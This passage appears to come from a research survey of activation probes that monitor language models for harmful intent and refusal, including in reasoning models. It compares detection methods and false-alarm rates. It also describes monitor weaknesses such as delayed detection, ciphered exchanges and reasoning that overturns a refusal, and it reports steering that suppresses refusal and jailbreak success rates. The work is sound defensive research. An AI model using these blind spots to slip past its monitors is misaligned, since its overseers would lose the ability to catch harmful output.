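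Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The older system, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses, had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The difference in rates could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

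### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

Averaging over 16 tokens doesn't prevent every false alarm caused by vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes of this kind still flag harmless discussions among biologists because a few technical terms dominate the score. They trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a single high-scoring window would count for less. On harmless training examples, they also penalised scores that varied sharply between windows.

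At a 1% false-positive rate, this improved the detection rate by about 36% over strong earlier probes that work during a response. However, the windows overlap, so one token with a very high score can raise 16 of them at once. The eight highest windows may therefore all contain the same word, so the method requires less independent evidence than it seems to.

The gains were much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where the new probe sometimes did slightly worse than the best alternative. He and colleagues suggest that these conversations are too short (about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for those about weapons) and that their labels follow looser definitions.

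He et al. also fine-tuned models to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful intent in the ciphered exchanges, with an AUROC of about 0.99. The ciphered text doesn't contain ordinary warning words, so the probes must have used something beyond vocabulary.

The comparison also shows a practical advantage of reading the prompt. Standard mean and attention pooling need the whole text before they can give a score. A monitor that pools over the response therefore has to wait until the model finishes, and the user may have read the answer by then. The prompt is complete before the response starts, so a monitor can pool over it without waiting.

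### Forecasting harm and following the topic

*AERIC* (2026) tries to flag a response before its harmful part appears. At each token of the response, it computes

g = f − αc + βr

The score f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The score c measures signs of a safe or supportive reply and lowers the total, so that emotional language alone doesn't trigger an alarm. The score r compares the current activation with a stored summary of the prompt's activations, and is higher when the difference resembles those found in unsafe answers. The constants α and β weight c and r.

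*AERIC*, applied to Qwen3 8B, had an AUROC of 0.71 on implicitly harmful dialogue and 0.86 on harmful advice. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard model had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.82. The confidence intervals overlap, so *AERIC*'s lead is uncertain. The difference in speed is much clearer, since *AERIC* increased response time by 2.3% and the guard model increased it by 79.4%.

Those AUROCs use the score at the end of each response, so they don't test early warning. In a separate test on openly harmful requests, *AERIC* triggered within the first 64 tokens on 47% to 74% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include any prompts the model was already refusing, where stopping the response would not prevent harm. The threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in the calibration data.

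A response monitor can track a response's topic as well as its harmfulness. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built TopicScope in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* to assign one of seven business topics to each token of a response. It reads sparse features from ten layers of the 1B and 4B Gemma 3 models. A causal model computes a token's activations the same way whether it is reading the token or has just written it. They could therefore train the monitor on finished synthetic conversations, with a single pass over each, and then use it unchanged while the model writes.

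Inserting off-topic passages, removing topics or changing their order lowered TopicScope's F1 score by at most 5 points. The monitor can show where a response moves from billing to legal advice, for example, which no reading of the prompt could do. It is less useful for refused requests, because a refusal is short and may not name its subject. When the refusal does name it, the monitor may only be detecting the words in the text.

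### Inserting the template tokens again

Any-Depth Alignment, the method of Zhang and colleagues, makes the model process the tokens that open an assistant's turn in the middle of a response. It works as follows:

1. The model writes part of its response, for example 100 tokens.
2. The system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the template tokens, as if a new answer were about to begin.
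3. A linear probe reads the activation at one of these tokens.
4. If the probe detects harm, the system stops the response. If not, it discards the copy and the model continues where it left off.

The inserted tokens resemble the end of an ordinary prompt, but the activation can also depend on what the model has written. In another version, the system lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the inserted template and stops the original response if those tokens contain a refusal.

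Zhang and colleagues sampled harmful and harmless conversations every 25 tokens and trained probes on about 600,000 of these samples. On separate conversations, probes at the inserted template tokens were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes at the last token the model had written did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest reading, sometimes clearer than the final template token. Inserting only a line break worked much worse than inserting the template tokens.

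The inserted template made most models refuse, so the activations at these tokens could reflect either harm or a renewed tendency to refuse. However, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters often failed to refuse after the template, and the probe still detected nearly all of the harmful responses. Its activations therefore contained a sign of harm that didn't lead to a refusal. The same sign may not have been present before the response began, because by the time of the check the model had processed harmful text as well as the request.

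Zhang and colleagues also report that activations from harmful and harmless conversations overlap right after the prompt and separate as the response gets longer. For Llama, they illustrate this by compressing each activation to two numbers. This compression can hide differences that a probe on all 4,096 numbers would find, so the overlap doesn't prove that the last prompt token lacks a harm signal. The growing separation still fits the idea that the response provides new evidence.

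The method still detects harmful prefilled responses close to 100% of the time after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. The extra computation depends on how often it checks. Llama 3 has five template tokens between the user's text and the response, so checking every 100 tokens adds about 5% to the number of tokens the model processes while it writes. This is more computation than an ordinary probe needs but much less than a second model would need. Delayed detection is harder to avoid than the extra computation. If harmful text starts just after one check, the user may receive almost 100 tokens of it before the next.

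### False alarms when harm is rare

The reading position also affects how many false alarms an operator has to handle. Suppose a service has a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. This share of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true figure will vary between services. Suppose also, generously, that every monitor catches all 100. The false-alarm rates reported for the different methods would then lead to these results:

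| Monitor and false-alarm rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Harmful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| *AERIC* at its 10% limit | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* on everyday instructions, 5.3% | about 53,000 | 0.2% |
| A probe set to 1%, as in the tests by He and colleagues | about 10,000 | 1% |
| The cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, which flags 0.05% of all traffic | 400 | 20% |

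The second row uses the detector's result for Llama on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. The detector's average false-alarm rate over seven harmless datasets was only 1.2%, but several of those datasets contain mathematics, programming or exam questions, which don't sound dangerous. An operator who tested the detector only on such questions would badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

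Even with the cascade, four out of five flags would be wrong under these assumptions. If only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10 of its 500 flags per million exchanges could be correct, or 2%. Refusing 490 harmless exchanges may still be acceptable at that scale, but suspending 490 users over them would not be.

The cascade's first stage doesn't have to be precise, because the second stage filters what it passes on. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges a day, and the second stage dismisses more than 99% of them, leaving 500 flags. A probe at the last prompt token with a false-alarm rate of about 5% could fill the same role with very little compute, and the second check could start before the model writes anything.

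But the cascade can't recover a request that its first stage misses. Karne's linear probe on the prompt caught 21% of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If all 100 harmful exchanges were of this kind, that probe would pass only about 21 to the second stage. A looser threshold would pass on more of them, along with more harmless exchanges. A probe that also runs during the response has more chances to catch the other 79, because the response may make the harm easier to detect.

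## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the request in ordinary language, before it gives its visible answer. "Just before the response" can then mean at the last prompt token, right before the reasoning starts, or at the end-of-thinking token, between the reasoning and the visible answer. These two positions may be thousands of tokens apart, and only the activation at the end-of-thinking token can depend on the chain of thought.

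In an ordinary chat model, a refusal probe at the last prompt token may be detecting only the refusal's opening words. But a reasoning model often starts its reasoning with something like "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, so a probe that still predicts the refusal must be using other information.

### Before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models of up to 20 billion parameters. They sampled one answer per prompt and had four safety classifiers vote on whether it was a refusal. They then trained a linear probe to predict the result of the vote from the final-layer activation at the first token of the reasoning.

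The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 across harmful and harmless prompts together. Ri and colleagues also give a range of 0.84 to 0.95, which seems to come from scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately. The second range is more informative because a probe can't do well among harmful prompts just by detecting that they are harmful, though it could still rely on how blatant they are. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning scored close to 0.5 in three models and 0.60 in GPT-OSS 20B.

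Probes at 20 positions in the prompt predicted the outcome poorly over most of the user's text and much better at the end. Ri and colleagues left out the template tokens, so the last position they probed is the last instruction token. They therefore took readings before and after the last prompt token but not at it, and the refusal is presumably predictable there too.

### The first sentences of the reasoning

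A predictable refusal needn't be final. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers for each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and measured how much the scores varied. These are the average standard deviations:

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after the same reasoning |
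|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop would appear even if the outcome were fixed before the reasoning, so that the choice of chain made no difference, because five answers often agree by chance. For example, if each answer independently had a 10% chance of being a refusal and otherwise complied fully, the average would be about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over groups of five. The drop in GPT-OSS is much too large for chance agreement alone to explain.

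Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill Llama always refused after three of its five chains of thought and always complied after the other two. As with random sampling in ordinary chat models, the activation at the last prompt token hadn't determined whether the model would refuse.

In this model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. All 15 continuations were refusals when the reasoning on that request opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but nearly all complied when it opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because the outcome depended on the reasoning, so the results don't show how common such cases are. On similar prompts, GPT-OSS settled on refusing or complying more gradually. The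 difference may come from training, since the R1-Distill models learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning while GPT-OSS learned to reason about safety rules.

Ri and colleagues found that little changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. They cut chains of thought short, sampled eight answers from each, and computed

variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The result is 0 if all eight answers have the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly. A single exception among the eight gives about 0.44. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, so more than half of the shortened chains must have led to eight identical outcomes.

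A model's written reasoning can give a misleading impression of deliberation. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer. In about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch already had the same outcome.

These results are compatible if most prompts lead strongly to one outcome from the start, while the outcome for the others depends on a few randomly sampled words early in the reasoning. A probe at the last prompt token can then have a high AUROC even though it can't predict the outcome for those other prompts.

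### Changing the activations and the reasoning

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested what causes refusals in R1-Distill Llama 8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and pushed its activations away from refusal, using a direction computed at the template tokens after the user's text. They varied what happened to the chain of thought:

| Activations | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
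|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written anew during the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Copied from the pushed model | 48% |

The model answered 43% of the time with a direction computed at the end of the reasoning and the original chain kept fixed. Both directions therefore affect refusal, but so does the written reasoning. A chain that argues for refusal can partly counteract the intervention, and a chain written under the intervention can make the unmodified model comply almost half the time.

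Yang and colleagues applied the push at every token, so their experiment can't show that the model's state at the end of the prompt or during the reasoning causes refusals by itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal directions from these two positions had fairly low cosine similarity, so a probe trained at one may work badly at the other.

### How the refusal signal rises and falls

Two studies followed the refusal signal through the reasoning and got results that seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues compared the final-layer activations of prompts that a model refused with those of prompts it answered:

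J = |m₁ − m₀|² / V

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the two groups, and V is the variance within the groups. J was high at the first token of the reasoning, low through the middle, and higher again at the end. Ri and colleagues call this the "refusal valley".

The valley could come from a rise in V, without the model becoming undecided. The reasoning usually starts with much the same word, but halfway through, each chain has reached a different one, which would increase V by itself. If the means are 2 apart and V is 4, J is 1. If V rises to 16 and the means stay 2 apart, J falls to 0.25.

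In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied one refusal probe to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the average refusal score rose, levelled off during the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end it. Models that refuse more reliably showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models that often comply recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses the refusal just before they answer.

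The evidence that the probe's score drops is stronger than the evidence that the score measures an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused AdvBench requests and answered harmless chats, so it may detect harm rather than refusal. They also trained it only at the final token, after the end of the reasoning, which is the kind of position where the scores are low. There is less reason to trust the high scores, which come from the middle of the reasoning. A model that recognises a harmful request throughout and never intends to refuse it could produce the same curve.

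Yin and colleagues have causal evidence that something suppresses refusals. They identified attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose output lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Switching off 3% of the model's heads reduced the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop in the refusal score smaller and refusals more common.

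The valley and the cliff can both be real because they come from different measurements. J measures how well refused and answered prompts separate, while Yin and colleagues averaged the refusal score over harmful prompts. If a model is about to answer most of the harmful prompts, the average score can fall at the end of the reasoning even as the prompts it will answer become easier to tell apart from the few it will refuse.

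### At the end of the reasoning

In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal probe on QwQ 32B's last-layer activations at the end-of-thinking token. They collected 5,234 responses to wrapped requests, harmless chats and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and had a language model label each response. The third group of prompts helps to separate refusal from harm. The probe was 89.19% accurate on the test responses, compared with about 52% for always guessing "refusal".

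A probe at this position still makes some errors, even though the model has finished reasoning and is about to answer. These errors could come from the probe, the labels or the model. R1-Distill Llama's answers varied after identical reasoning, so the outcome isn't always final at this point, though in GPT-OSS it nearly is.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found that a single token at the end can be a poor place to read. They predicted whether the final answer would be harmful, so a refusal and a harmless answer count the same. Their probes take both the prompt and the chain of thought as input, so their "last token" appears to be the end of the reasoning rather than the last prompt token. They tested seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with four kinds of training data. Averaged over the models, the AUROCs on one test set were:

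| Training data | Last token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts inside a question about harm | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Labelled responses inside such a question | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Labelled texts in the chat format | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The probe was trained on reasoning like that in the test only in the last row, and there the last token does much better. So its poor performance in the other rows probably comes partly from training at one kind of token and testing at another. Even in the last row, the last token scores about 10 points below max pooling, a clearer advantage for pooling than in ordinary chat models. Single-token scores were also unstable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

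Chrabąszcz and colleagues then tracked the max-pooled score through the reasoning and trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its trend and where it settles. They compared this classifier with the original probe in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier's was 0.217 higher on average. Harm detection also improved gradually as the monitor processed more of the reasoning, whereas a reading at the last prompt token can't improve this way because it is taken before the reasoning begins.

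### When reasoning reverses a likely refusal

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house and adds that it is for a novel. At the last prompt token, a refusal probe gives a 90% chance of refusal. The model then generates reasoning that starts by classifying the question as one about burglary, goes on to conclude that a crime scene needs realistic detail, and ends with a plan for the answer. At the end-of-thinking token, a second probe gives a 20% chance of refusal, and the model explains how to open the lock.

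The first monitor reports that a refusal is likely. Its estimate may still be correct, because if its probabilities are accurate, one in ten such prompts gets an answer. But an operator who skips further checks whenever a refusal seems likely would miss this request.

The second monitor shows that the model is about to answer, in time to block the answer. A low refusal score alone is no reason for alarm, because most harmless requests would also get one. The operator also needs a sign of harm or a comparison between the two readings. Here the chance of refusal fell by 70 percentage points between the two. Yin and colleagues used a similar difference, between the refusal score during the reasoning and at its end, to choose about 700 safety-training examples from 40,000. Training on them cut the attack success rate on JBB from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another.

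Something like this hypothetical case seems to happen in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* that three R1-Distill models handled harmful requests from WildJailbreak much more safely with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, 54% to 64% of the attacks succeeded. This isn't direct evidence about the last prompt token, because turning reasoning off usually means adding an empty chain of thought, which changes the text before the answer.

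They also trained models to refuse harmful requests before any reasoning. In six models, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 44–69% to at most 3.7%. In a model trained this way, a refusal reading at the last prompt token should be more reliable, because less reasoning follows that could reverse the refusal.

Reasoning can also turn a likely answer into a refusal. Ri and colleagues found that the most common outcome for each prompt was the same with reasoning on and off for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the outcome changed, reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while it tended to make GPT-OSS refuse more. The first monitor would therefore sometimes predict that GPT-OSS will answer a request the model then refuses.

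Waiting for the reasoning to end takes time, and if the user can see the chain of thought, harmful details may appear there before the second monitor produces a result. But the operator can also learn from the reasoning what a refused request was about. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, GPT-OSS refused a request about setting up a drug laboratory with a single sentence that didn't mention the subject. The model had named both the laboratory and the policy category, "Illicit behavior", in its chain of thought. An operator who can read that text could record the subject without decoding it from an activation.
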